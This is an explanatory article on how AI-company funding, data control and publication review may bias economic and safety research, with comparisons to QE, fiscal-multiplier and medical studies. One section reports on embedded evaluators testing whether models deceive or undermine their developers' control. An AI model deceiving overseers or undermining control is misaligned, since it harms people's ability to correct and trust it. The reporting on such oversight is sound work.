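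But Kempf also found signs of favouritism: optimism about a particular bank's deal made an analyst more likely to get a job at that bank, though optimistic ratings didn't improve job prospects in general. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, found a similar pattern using other agencies' ratings as a benchmark. Before changing jobs, analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers, but there was no evidence that they did so for other firms they rated.

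Career hopes seem most likely to distort a researcher's judgement of a particular employer. A safety researcher who wants to impress the whole industry has good reason to do careful work, but one who is testing Claude while hoping for a job at Anthropic also has some reason to be lenient. The risk is greater in AI than in finance if only a few companies hire for such work, because a researcher who offends one of them loses a large share of the available jobs.

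Kempf's results offer some reassurance about the quality of the work that ambitious researchers do, but not about which work they choose. Moody's analysts had to rate deals, and later corrections exposed their mistakes. A researcher can avoid an awkward question, and no later correction will reveal that they did.

### What would happen without company money

Company funding is easier to defend when the alternative is no study at all. Anthropic points out that existing evidence about AI in workplaces is observational and short-term, and that American support for displaced workers assumes joblessness is temporary. It wants to pay for trials that could fill such gaps, including a "fire drill" in which one state would rapidly expand selected retraining programmes to see whether they still worked. Public agencies could have paid for such a test, but if none was going to, Anthropic's money widens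 the range of research, even though Anthropic chose the question.

Speed is also part of the case. The headline of *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes hundreds of economists as "flying blind" on AI. Anthropic argues that AI may change society too quickly for traditional research funding and publication to keep up. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, has written that publishing quickly helps policymakers and business leaders while they can still act on the results.

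Companies have also done a good deal of the safety research that universities might have done. Strauss and colleagues found that 16% of company papers on generative AI concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% of university papers. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies avoid safety research, though they don't justify the thin coverage of misinformation.

This defence works for the studies that companies choose to fund, but not for questions that neither companies nor public agencies will fund. Keynes expects the laboratories to face more pressure to promote a favourable story as the public becomes more hostile to AI. Researchers who are independent of the companies will then matter more, and they will need other sources of funding.

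According to Tax Research UK, Stephen Kinsella argues that academic attention is scarce and that AI companies can fund economics on a scale comparable to established public programmes. He worries that if AI offers money, prestige, interesting problems and good careers, economists will move towards it, and research on inequality, climate change, health and migration may suffer.

Kinsella is making a prediction, and Tax Research UK cites no count of economists who have abandoned those subjects. Some economists may hardly need to change topic. One who studies inequality could apply to Anthropic's fund to test income support, but would then be studying inequality caused by AI and might have less time for inequality caused by housing or inheritance.

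Kinsella compares the new AI money with funding from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, which backed researchers with alternative ideas after the 2008 financial crisis to try to challenge orthodox economics. The institute did worthwhile work but didn't transform the discipline. This may mean economists are harder to redirect than AI funding's critics fear. Kinsella thinks AI money may have more effect because it is creating institutions that gather talent in one place and influence which questions economists study.

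## Who controls the data and the right to publish

An economist who has chosen a question about AI may still need a company's data to answer it. The company can then narrow or stop the project at several points, some of them months after it approved the topic. OpenAI's published terms for its Economic Research Exchange identify these points in much more detail than Microsoft has given for its fellowships.

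### From application to release

Suppose an economist has payroll records from several hundred accounting firms and wants to know whether firms that start using ChatGPT hire fewer trainees. She would need OpenAI's records of which firms use ChatGPT, how much, and since when.

OpenAI has to approve the topic first. According to its application form, applicants whose proposals match the company's current priorities may get a follow-up conversation, and the person who would do the analysis may have to pass a technical screening. In its call for proposals, OpenAI doesn't promise to explain rejections, so a rejected economist might never learn whether the company disliked her question, her method or her request for sensitive data.

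Her proposal must also list which analyses, outputs, regions and stakeholders are in scope and which are not. If she proposes to study hiring and later notices that trainees' pay is falling, OpenAI could decline to extend the project to cover pay. Fixing the scope early limits how much customer data anyone handles and discourages researchers from searching the data for a striking result, but it also makes it harder to follow up on unexpected findings.

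OpenAI doesn't seem to choose only researchers who expect dramatic effects. Its first cohort includes Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago, who co-wrote a 2025 study finding that chatbots had made almost no difference to Danish workers' pay or hours.

OpenAI provides data under a nondisclosure agreement, and researchers must finish the contracting and data-access steps before they begin analysis. The agreement can protect the accounting firms, which may not want competitors to know how they use ChatGPT. It could also stop the economist from telling readers that OpenAI had refused her particular records. The published terms don't address whether she could disclose a refusal, which affects how much readers can learn from her paper.

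OpenAI then decides which variables she gets. On the application form, researchers state how detailed the data must be, the unit of analysis, and whether they need to link the data to an outside source. The economist would ask for monthly use by each firm, linked to her payroll records. OpenAI might approve only quarterly totals for the whole accounting industry. If her own records showed that half the firms cut trainee hiring by 10% and the other half raised it by 10%, she couldn't tell which half had adopted ChatGPT, and her study would fail even though no one had altered her results.

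OpenAI might have a good reason to refuse the link, since matching payroll and usage records could reveal a lot about individual firms. But an outsider couldn't tell from the quarterly table whether OpenAI had refused in order to protect customers or to avoid an awkward finding.

Once the analysis starts, researchers must share intermediate findings with OpenAI's economists and take part in periodic discussions of their results. This can improve a paper, because OpenAI's staff know how the company records its data and could warn researchers that an apparent jump in use came from a change in the product. But OpenAI would also learn of an unwelcome result well before the public did, while the researchers still depended on the company for data. The published terms don't mention a right to stop a project at this stage, but they require each proposal to define "failure conditions".

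One suggested milestone is a "design lock", the point at which the researcher fixes the study's design. This could protect her as well as OpenAI. If she had committed to measuring trainee hiring before she saw the data, neither side could quietly switch to a more flattering measure later. The protection would be stronger if readers could see the locked design, but OpenAI doesn't promise to publish it.

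OpenAI promises researchers independence in design and analysis but not in publication. It reviews drafts for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The application form asks applicants to describe any papers, conference talks, policy briefs and datasets they expect to produce, so OpenAI knows from the start what it may have to review.

### Privacy and the broader grounds for review

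Privacy reviewers check whether a reader could identify a user or customer from the paper. Competent reviewers will usually agree on the answer, and the remedy is usually small. For example, if only three firms in a town use ChatGPT, the economist can combine that town's data with its neighbours' and keep her conclusion. Legal review is similar when lawyers are enforcing a promise OpenAI has made to a customer.

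Judgments about accuracy are harder to separate from OpenAI's interests. The company can correct mistakes about what a variable measures, which any careful researcher would want. But economists often disagree about whether an estimate is credible, and OpenAI would be judging estimates of the harm its own product does. In the call for proposals, OpenAI also says that "we will not make external claims without credible measurement". That rule is sensible, but OpenAI doesn't specify who decides whether a measurement is credible.

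Context is the broadest of the four grounds. A reviewer might ask the economist to explain that the firms she studied are unusually large, which would help readers. The reviewer might also ask for a paragraph on productivity gains beside her finding about lost jobs, and she would have to decide whether resisting was worth a delay. Readers seem to care about this kind of power. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, trust fell by 52% when a company kept the right to review a paper based on its data, and rose by 12% when it gave up that right.

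These terms were preliminary, and the signed contracts for the 14 projects aren't public, so outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's review is a quick check with a deadline or amounts to a veto. Some reformers want researchers to publish such agreements alongside their papers.

OpenAI said at launch that the programme would produce "credible, independent evidence". The promise of independent analysis supports that description, but whether researchers can publish independently depends on contracts that readers can't see. The programme also has little track record. OpenAI posted the first cohort in August 2026 and most projects will take longer than a few months, so few papers can have reached the final review.

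### Data that anyone can download

Anthropic lets anyone download its Economic Index data on how Claude is used. Economists who use the data don't have to propose a topic or show Anthropic a draft, so if they find that Claude is replacing junior accountants, they can publish that immediately.

Anthropic still decides which products and dates the release covers, uses its own model to sort conversations into categories, and publishes totals instead of the conversations. An outsider can recalculate Anthropic's percentages but can't read the conversations to check whether the model sorted them correctly. The choice of products can also matter a lot. Google's July report, for example, left out the business tools that companies are most likely to use for automation.

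Open data wouldn't solve the problem of the economist with the payroll records either, because she needs usage figures for individual firms, which Anthropic couldn't responsibly publish. She would have to choose between data she can write about freely and data that might answer her question. Research on the economics of AI probably needs both, because open releases are a better basis for criticising the company that supplies the data, while questions about particular employers will usually require a private agreement.

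### Pressure in practice

The best-known complaint about publication at an AI company comes from an employee, Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who left OpenAI in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which summarises a *WIRED* report from that December, says he had grown frustrated with limits on publishing certain kinds of work. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". *WIRED*'s sources said that at least one other member of his team had left.

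OpenAI told *WIRED* that the team rigorously analyzes AI's effects on the economy, including where disruption may arise. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but was also expected to help solve the problems, because it was the one putting AI into the world. That is a reasonable view of a company's duties, but it is also roughly what Cunningham was complaining about, because a research team will publish less about problems if it must wait for solutions first.

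The public evidence doesn't settle how far OpenAI went in restricting what its researchers published. Much of *WIRED*'s account relied on unnamed sources, and people who disagree about what a company should publish can see the same decision as censorship or as ordinary editing. But Cunningham was close to the work and put his complaint in writing to colleagues who could have contradicted him.

OpenAI had earlier disputes over research. Miles Brundage, who led its AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its economic researchers under the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Fortune (2024) described Brundage as not the first person there to have trouble over research they wanted to publish. It reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had berated Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the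 company. Georgetown University, where Toner worked, had already published the paper when Altman complained.

Brad Carson's account also concerns employees, in this case former academics whom technology companies stopped from publishing policy papers. He told Tiku that he didn't really blame the companies, which are "not in the business of truth-telling". An employer can usually decide what its staff publish under its name, and most new employees know this. Company control over a professor's paper is more troubling, because readers can take the university's name as a sign that nobody could have blocked the paper.

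A company can also influence research long before publication by choosing which data to provide. In July 2022 the *Guardian* reported, from a large leak of Uber's internal files, that the company had paid academics in Europe and the United States for research it could use in its lobbying. In leaked messages, staff also discussed what data an academic should receive. A company that chooses the data carefully has less need to block the paper, and the academic may never learn what the company withheld. This evidence concerns Uber, not AI companies, but it shows why a promise of independent analysis isn't enough when the company supplies the data.

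### Publication rights for safety evaluators

Safety evaluators, outside organisations that test models and check companies' claims about risk, have dealt with many of the same problems more openly than economists have. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some evaluators work inside the companies' offices with access to unreleased information, and the evaluators published many of the conditions.

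METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gained stronger publication rights over the year. Its earlier agreements had required it to get companies' approval before publishing. The four companies that took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, couldn't block publication. They could still redact information or withdraw without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left.

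A review that METR published on 20 October followed older and stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept its conclusions, including that the risk report was "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing that criticism. But because it held a veto, if the review had been favourable, readers couldn't have known whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsh one.

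By then Anthropic had announced new terms, under which six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's and could publish without an Anthropic veto, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some material private: it could help malicious actors, or it could contain commercially sensitive information, such as details of computing and training.

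The first reports under the new arrangement came out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

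METR could still state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and tell readers whether its findings depended on that evidence. It listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts who might have interpreted it differently can't examine it.

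The new terms did let METR disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Readers know that an informed outsider disagreed, though they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

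On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The conditions differ by assessor, and Apollo and Transluce have described theirs in the most detail.

| Work | What the company can remove or stop | What the evaluator can tell readers |
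| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Any part of the review, or all of it | That Anthropic made no redactions |
| METR's November reports on Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | How redactions affect the conclusions |
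| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Under an unusual condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from a misremembered conversation, but it could also prevent Apollo from publishing a true account from an engineer who has no document to prove it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to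 describe such limits an essential part of the pilot.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, faces the tightest restriction. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in December, to check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about such models. The public report would therefore leave out any deception found only in an internal model.

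A complete version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. The committee can act on findings that the public never sees, which is a meaningful safeguard if its members are willing to challenge the company. But the Foundation's wealth depends heavily on OpenAI's success. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

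The other two assessments differ in how much the assessor controls. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some findings as it works. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weaker public check.

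Delayed publication is a separate problem. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September, which included time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers commonly give companies this time, because publishing a way past a model's safeguards before the company fixes it would help attackers. The argument is weaker for a finding that OpenAI's tests are poor, which is much less useful to attackers. A delay could also let a company release a model before customers learn about its problems.

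The evaluators have mostly avoided direct payment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that the organisation accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it model access and tokens. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the companies they assess and shouldn't depend on them financially. These are good rules, but evaluators still can't do much of their work if the companies stop giving them access to leading models.

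Critics have focused on how much the assessors will see. Altman pledged in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the choice of partners and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

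OpenAI has made clearer promises about publication to safety evaluators than to economists. In November 2025 it said it was disclosing the confidentiality and publication terms it sets for outside testers. Under its terms with Apollo, one of those testers, OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The published terms of OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange contain no such promise, and they don't give economists an explicit right to tell readers what OpenAI asked them to remove.

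## Whether sponsored studies reach different results

Companies can influence research through review rights, gated data and the hope of a job, but that doesn't prove that results change. A direct test is to collect many studies of one question, sort them by who funded the work or employed the authors, and compare the results. Medical researchers have done this dozens of times, but economists have rarely tried it. Barrios and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2025 and found only two economics papers that had measured the effect of conflicts of interest on results, one about central banks and the other about government spending.

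### Central banks judging their own policy

In quantitative easing (QE), a central bank creates money to buy bonds, hoping to raise output and inflation. Central banks also employ many of the economists who study whether it works. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) collected 54 studies of QE's effects in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area. To make the estimates comparable, it expressed each as the peak rise in output or prices from purchases worth 1% of GDP.

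| | At least one central-bank author | No central-bank author |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average effect on output | 0.28% | 0.11% |
| Median effect on output | 0.18% | 0.10% |
| Average effect on prices | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| Found a statistically significant effect on output | All | Half |
| Found a statistically significant effect on prices | 89% | 75% |

A statistically significant effect is one too large to be easily explained by chance. The difference between "all" and "half" is large, but it comes from few studies. The averages imply that only about ten of the 41 estimates compared came from papers without a central-bank author.

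Career incentives may explain part of the gap. Fabo and colleagues looked at 33 cases in which a central banker's job record changed within five years of a paper's release. Reporting an effect on output one standard deviation larger was associated with a gain of about 0.6 of a rank, where a full rank is the step from Economist to Senior Economist. Researchers at Germany's Bundesbank, whose leaders had publicly criticised QE, found smaller effects on output than academics did, though only two Bundesbank papers covered output.

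Managers could also produce the pattern by withholding papers, even if no researcher changed a result. In a survey of 24 central banks, 18 said they at least sometimes refused to release papers because the results were "not robust or not significant". A bank that did this consistently would publish only significant findings. But the surveyed banks overlap only modestly with those whose economists wrote the 54 studies.

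Weale and Wieladek argued in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* (2023) that a few very large estimates account for much of the gap. When they used methods that give outliers less weight, the difference in the peak effect on output fell from 0.16 percentage points to 0.06 or 0.02, depending on the method, and was no longer statistically significant. The findings about careers and favourable language held up. Both used to work at the Bank of England, and they disclose that the sample includes their own research on QE.

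Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues replied in a second paper, also titled *Fifty Shades of QE*, that most of the outliers came from influential papers in respectable journals and that they saw no reason to give the outliers less weight. SUERF's policy brief on the reply, *Fifty shades of QE* (2023), describes the difference as a "larger right tail", meaning central bankers wrote more of the papers with very large estimates. The typical central-bank paper was therefore only moderately more favourable than the typical academic one, but a policymaker who relies on the best-known papers may well encounter the large estimates.

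Central bankers are employees studying their employer's policy. Their closest counterparts in AI are the Google staff who wrote the company's July report on AI and work. Professors with a $25,000 grant from OpenAI have much less at stake. Fabo and colleagues also found that papers written entirely by central bankers usually reported larger effects than those with academic co-authors. The European Central Bank published the Fabo study in its own working paper series, which is some evidence that central banks tolerate criticism.

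### Grants and government spending

A fiscal multiplier measures how much output changes when a government changes its spending or taxes. If the multiplier is 0.85, an extra £1 of spending raises output by 85p. Politicians who want to spend more have reason to prefer large multipliers. *Biases in fiscal multiplier estimates* (Asatryan, Havlik and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,069 estimates from 104 studies and found that the estimates averaged roughly 0.85.

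Barrios and colleagues summarise Asatryan and colleagues' paper as showing that government-financed research finds multipliers 33% larger than unfunded research. That figure matches the paper's broader comparison of the 30 studies that acknowledged a project grant from any source with the 74 that didn't. Multipliers in the first group were 0.28 higher, equal to 33% of the average, after adjusting for the type of model and other differences. The gap shrank to about 0.18 when Asatryan and colleagues also adjusted for the authors' countries.

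Asatryan and colleagues found only weak support for the idea that funders' interests matter. Multipliers were 0.54 higher in studies funded by national science agencies than in unfunded studies. For studies funded directly by governments and ministries, which have the more obvious stake, the difference was only 0.10, too small to distinguish from chance. Multipliers were 0.36 lower in studies funded by foundations and research institutes.

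Economists' own views also predicted their results. Those who favoured free markets reported multipliers 0.10 to 0.21 lower than those who favoured a larger role for government, although the difference was not statistically significant in every analysis. So an economist who takes no outside money may still have a bias about as large as the one associated with a grant.

International teams showed fewer signs of either problem. This may be because co-authors from different countries challenge each other's assumptions, or because less biased researchers are more willing to join such teams. If the first explanation is right, an AI company that wanted credible results could fund teams whose members disagree.

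### Economists on executive pay

Luigi Zingales, one of Barrios's co-authors, studied economists' views on executive pay using a University of Chicago panel of prominent economists who are regularly polled for their opinions. Panel members responded to the statement that the typical chief executive of a listed American company is paid more than he or she contributes to its value. Economists who had served on a corporate board were four times as likely as the others to disagree.

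This evidence concerns opinions, and it doesn't show that board seats changed them. Companies may invite economists who already think executives deserve their pay, and directors may learn something about the job that outsiders don't know.

Zingales (2014) found in *Preventing Economists' Capture* that papers favourable to management were more likely to appear in economics journals and were cited more. Business school professors wrote more of these papers than other economists did. If journals prefer one kind of answer, they can skew a literature even when no company has funded any of it.

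Zingales argues that economists face the same incentives as regulators who grow too close to an industry. They need companies' data, and the best-paid outside work tends to come from business. In lawsuits, for example, defendants can usually spend more on expert witnesses than plaintiffs can, so it pays better to be known for defending companies. He accepts that economists can also face pressure to criticize business, because those who write for the general public may cater to readers who want such criticism.

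### Odds ratios in medical research

Medicine has far more evidence. Barrios and colleagues gathered 53 articles on whether industry ties are associated with favourable results. They searched a medical database, kept articles from highly ranked journals, used an OpenAI model to discard irrelevant ones, and checked the rest by hand. Most of the 53 articles each compared many studies.

They summarised the differences as odds ratios. The odds of a result are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. In one set of psychiatric drug trials, 526 industry-funded findings significantly favoured the drug and 657 didn't, so the odds were 0.80. Among findings without industry funding, 262 significantly favoured the drug and 887 didn't, so the odds were 0.30. Dividing 0.80 by 0.30 gives an odds ratio of about 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean funding made no difference.

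In this example, favourable findings made up 44% of the industry-funded findings and 23% of the others, so they were about twice as common with industry funding, even though the odds ratio is 2.7. The last column of the table converts each odds ratio into a percentage, assuming that half of independent studies favour the product.

| Type of research | Odds ratio | Sponsored studies favouring the product, if 50% of independent ones do |
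| --- | --- | --- |
| Observational studies | 22.4 | 96% |
| Cost-effectiveness studies | 2.09 | 68% |
| Analyses that pool earlier reviews | 1.37 | 58% |
| Randomised trials | 1.26 | 56% |
| All types | 1.39 | 58% |

The overall figure therefore amounts to a gap of about eight percentage points. The gap would be smaller if 80% of independent studies favoured the product, because a ratio of 1.39 would then raise the share among sponsored studies to only 85%.

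The ratio of 22.4 is weak evidence about ordinary observational research, such as an analysis of payroll records, because the category consists mostly of assessments of review articles, treatment guidelines, and papers on tobacco and indoor tanning. In one comparison, 29 of 31 review articles on passive smoking by authors with tobacco industry ties reached conclusions that suited the industry, compared with 10 of 75 by other authors. The difference is alarming, but the tobacco industry was deliberately spreading doubt.

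### Why trials may be harder to bias

Barrios and colleagues suggest that randomised trials show less bias because researchers have to register them in advance and follow an accepted protocol. If a team has committed to measuring deaths after one year, it can't easily switch to blood pressure after six months because those results look better. Cost-effectiveness studies leave more room for judgement. Researchers may have to assume how long a drug's benefits last, and a small change in that assumption can make a drug that looked like poor value look like good value.

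The explanation makes sense, but the low figure for trials, 1.26, depends heavily on one review. Barrios and colleagues gave more weight to articles with narrower margins of error. A review of antidepressants, which covered only 26 trials and had an odds ratio of 1.07, has such a narrow margin that it gets roughly four-fifths of the weight in the trial average and more than half of the weight in the overall average of 1.39. The median of the 27 trial entries is 3.2, slightly higher than the median for cost-effectiveness studies. Sponsorship may therefore make more difference in trials than the 1.26 average suggests.

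Registration also does little to control how authors describe their results. For 16 of the 27 trial entries, the outcome was the authors' conclusion or interpretation. Conclusions can differ from results, as in a comparison of early laboratory studies of statins, which lower cholesterol. Only 9 of 17 industry-sponsored studies had significant results in the drug's favour, compared with 18 of 25 other studies. Yet 18 of 19 sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others. The numbers are too small to rule out chance, but the gap between results and conclusions is a reason to read the results as well as the abstract.

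Most research on the economics of AI gives researchers at least as much discretion as a cost-effectiveness study does. Google's team had to decide which products to include, how to match conversations to occupations, and what counted as automating a task. Economists who forecast AI's effect on growth have to assume how quickly firms will adopt it and how well it will work, much as economists who model QE have to make assumptions about the whole economy.

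Some AI research is closer to a medical trial, such as the randomised tests that Anthropic's fund wants to pay for. Researchers could register these tests, and OpenAI's suggested "design lock" serves a similar purpose. Fixing the methods in advance would also improve tests of AI models, since a safety researcher can otherwise keep changing the prompts or the scoring until a model looks safe or dangerous.

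### Whether the difference is bias

Sponsors may back more promising projects. An AI company might try its product at many firms and pay for full studies only where early results are good. If 80% of those studies find a benefit, compared with 50% of studies at firms chosen by outsiders, the odds ratio is 4, even if every researcher is honest and every result is correct. Drug companies similarly have reason to fund trials of drugs that did well in early tests.

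This kind of selection can still mislead people. The company's studies would be accurate for the firms they covered, but a manager at an ordinary firm who read them would expect too much.

Researchers also choose their sponsors and employers. Fabo and colleagues acknowledge that economists who believe in government intervention may be drawn to central banks, while sceptics stay in universities. Asatryan and colleagues similarly note that grants may go to people whose earlier work favoured certain conclusions. The economists who have joined Google and Anthropic had already published work on AI's potential benefits, so further optimistic papers from them would not show that their employers changed their views.

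Fabo and colleagues tested one version of this objection, that central banks produce better research. Central-bank and academic papers had similar publication records and appeared in journals of similar standing, and the gap was much the same among published papers alone. But this doesn't establish which group was right, and Fabo and colleagues say academics may be biased towards finding no effect.

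Central bankers described quantitative easing more favourably in their abstracts than academics did, even when both groups reported effects of the same size. Better projects can't explain this difference in language, though sincere enthusiasm could. The result was also weaker when Fabo and colleagues compared papers that reported similar effects on inflation.

Withheld papers could also produce a gap. Fabo and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that senior World Bank officials blocked a study suggesting elites in poor countries had diverted foreign aid to offshore accounts. The bank released it after a long delay. If an institution holds back unwelcome papers, its published research will look more favourable than the work its staff did, and readers can't tell why by comparing the published papers.

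### Testing for a difference in AI research

The two economics papers that Barrios and colleagues found are about public institutions, so neither can show how much AI company money changes results. Research on companies' ties to AI academics, including the studies by Strauss and colleagues and by Abdalla and Abdalla, has often not measured this effect.

A small effect would be hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 50% and 58% favourable results at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 600 company-funded papers and 600 independent ones on comparable questions. Even a gap as large as the one in cost-effectiveness research would take about 120 papers in each group to detect, and OpenAI's first cohort has 14 projects.

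Comparing the same researchers before and after they receive company money would require fewer papers than comparing different researchers, because it removes fixed differences between people. Anders Humlum, for example, co-wrote his Danish study of chatbots before he joined the first cohort of OpenAI's programme. His next results may differ simply because the technology has improved, so a fair test would also have to follow similar economists who stayed outside the programme.

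## How much readers discount conflicted papers

Readers may trust a sponsored paper less even if the sponsorship made no difference to its results. In economics, the most detailed evidence comes from the survey by Barrios and colleagues, who derived two measures from the answers. The trust reduction is the percentage by which a reader's trust in a result falls when they learn of a conflict. The conflict discount is the estimated percentage of value that a conflicted paper loses compared with an identical paper without a conflict. The trust reduction comes fairly directly from the answers, while the discount also depends on how common readers expect conflicts to be.

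### The survey

In September and October 2023, each respondent read nine scenarios in random order, seven about economics and two about science. Each scenario began with a finding, for example that a trading strategy makes money, and respondents rated how much they believed it. They then read a disclosure, such as a payment to the author from a company that uses the strategy, and rated their trust in the result on a seven-point scale, from complete distrust to complete trust.

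Barrios and colleagues randomly varied each scenario's details, including the size of a payment and who made it. They told respondents that every paper had appeared in a highly reputable peer-reviewed journal. In almost every scenario the author had disclosed the tie, so respondents weren't reacting to an attempt to hide it.

| Group | Invited | Response rate | Answers used | Average trust reduction in the economics scenarios |
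| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading economists | 3,051 | 18% | 469 | 25% |
| Other academic economists | 12,336 | 8% | 777 | 29% |
| US adults | 1,500 | Polling panel | 1,280 | 34% |

The leading economists belonged to NBER, its European counterpart CEPR, or a University of Chicago panel of experts. The fourth column leaves out people who failed an attention check.

A response rate of 18% is high for a survey of this kind, but the results could still be biased. The invitations explained the purpose of the survey, and most went out in the name of Luigi Zingales, who has argued for years that business interests can capture economists. Economists who agree with him may have been more likely to reply.

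To check whether the economists who replied were unusually sensitive to conflicts, Barrios and colleagues compared the groups' reactions to the two science scenarios. Trust fell by 42% to 44% in all three groups, including the public, whom the polling company had recruited without mentioning the topic. The researchers concluded that the economists were not unusually sensitive. The check is weak, because economists reacted less than the public did to conflicts in economics. If economists in general also react less to conflicts in science, an equal reaction would suggest that the more sensitive ones had replied.

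Zingales's earlier work also gives him an intellectual stake in finding that conflicts damage trust. By the paper's own estimate, a conflict of that kind reduces a paper's value by 13%.

### What lowered trust most

| What respondents learned | Average trust reduction |
| --- | --- |
| A company with an interest in the result gave the author a research grant | 34% |
| Such a company paid the author a consulting fee | 40% |
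| The consulting fee was $10,000 | 37% |
| The consulting fee was $1 million | 44% |
| The author was seeking a seat on a corporate board | 42% |
| A company supplied proprietary data | 20% |
| A company supplied the data and had the right to review the paper | 52% |
| The author had already written a book supporting the result | 12% |

Raising the fee a hundredfold lowered trust by only another seven percentage points. Barrios and colleagues think this fits motivated reasoning better than the idea that researchers sell their results, since a larger bribe should get a more biased result. But each respondent saw only one amount, and people often react weakly to the size of a number when they have nothing to compare it with.

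Among leading economists, even a $10,000 grant lowered trust by 21%, and a $1 million grant lowered it by 32%. So an economist with $25,000 from OpenAI could lose a good deal of credibility, even if AI companies' grants are too small to sway a leading academic.

Readers also considered whether the result suited the company. In a scenario about a ride-sharing firm, proprietary data lowered trust by 27% when the study favoured the industry and by 13% when it didn't. Publicly available data raised trust by 4%.

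The largest fall, 52%, was in a scenario where the credit card company that supplied the data had a right to review and could also control which findings became public. The figure is therefore a better guide to how readers would react to a veto than to a check for private information. It may overstate the reaction to OpenAI's review terms, depending on what the signed contracts allow.

Trust rose when the credit card company gave up these rights. The paper reports an increase of 12% in its results but 17% in its discussion of reforms. The 12% figure is almost certainly correct, because it matches both Chicago Booth's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research* and an average of the three groups weighted by size. Trust rose by 19% among leading economists and 23% among other economists, but by only 3% among the public, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

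Some of the public's distrust may be a reaction to disclosure itself. In one scenario, a researcher who had written a book in favour of higher taxes published a study of taxes and growth. The public's trust fell by 19% whether the study supported the book or contradicted it, although a researcher who contradicts their own book is, if anything, more believable. Economists' trust, by contrast, fell by 5% when the study supported the book and rose by 4% when it didn't.

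Economists lost less trust in a conflicted paper when it was in their own specialism. When the trading study's author had received $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 15% among financial economists and 36% among specialists in industrial organisation, the study of competition and market power. In a scenario about supermarket mergers, where the author had earned $400,000 as an expert witness for a supermarket chain, trust fell by 39% among financial economists and 23% among industrial organisation specialists.

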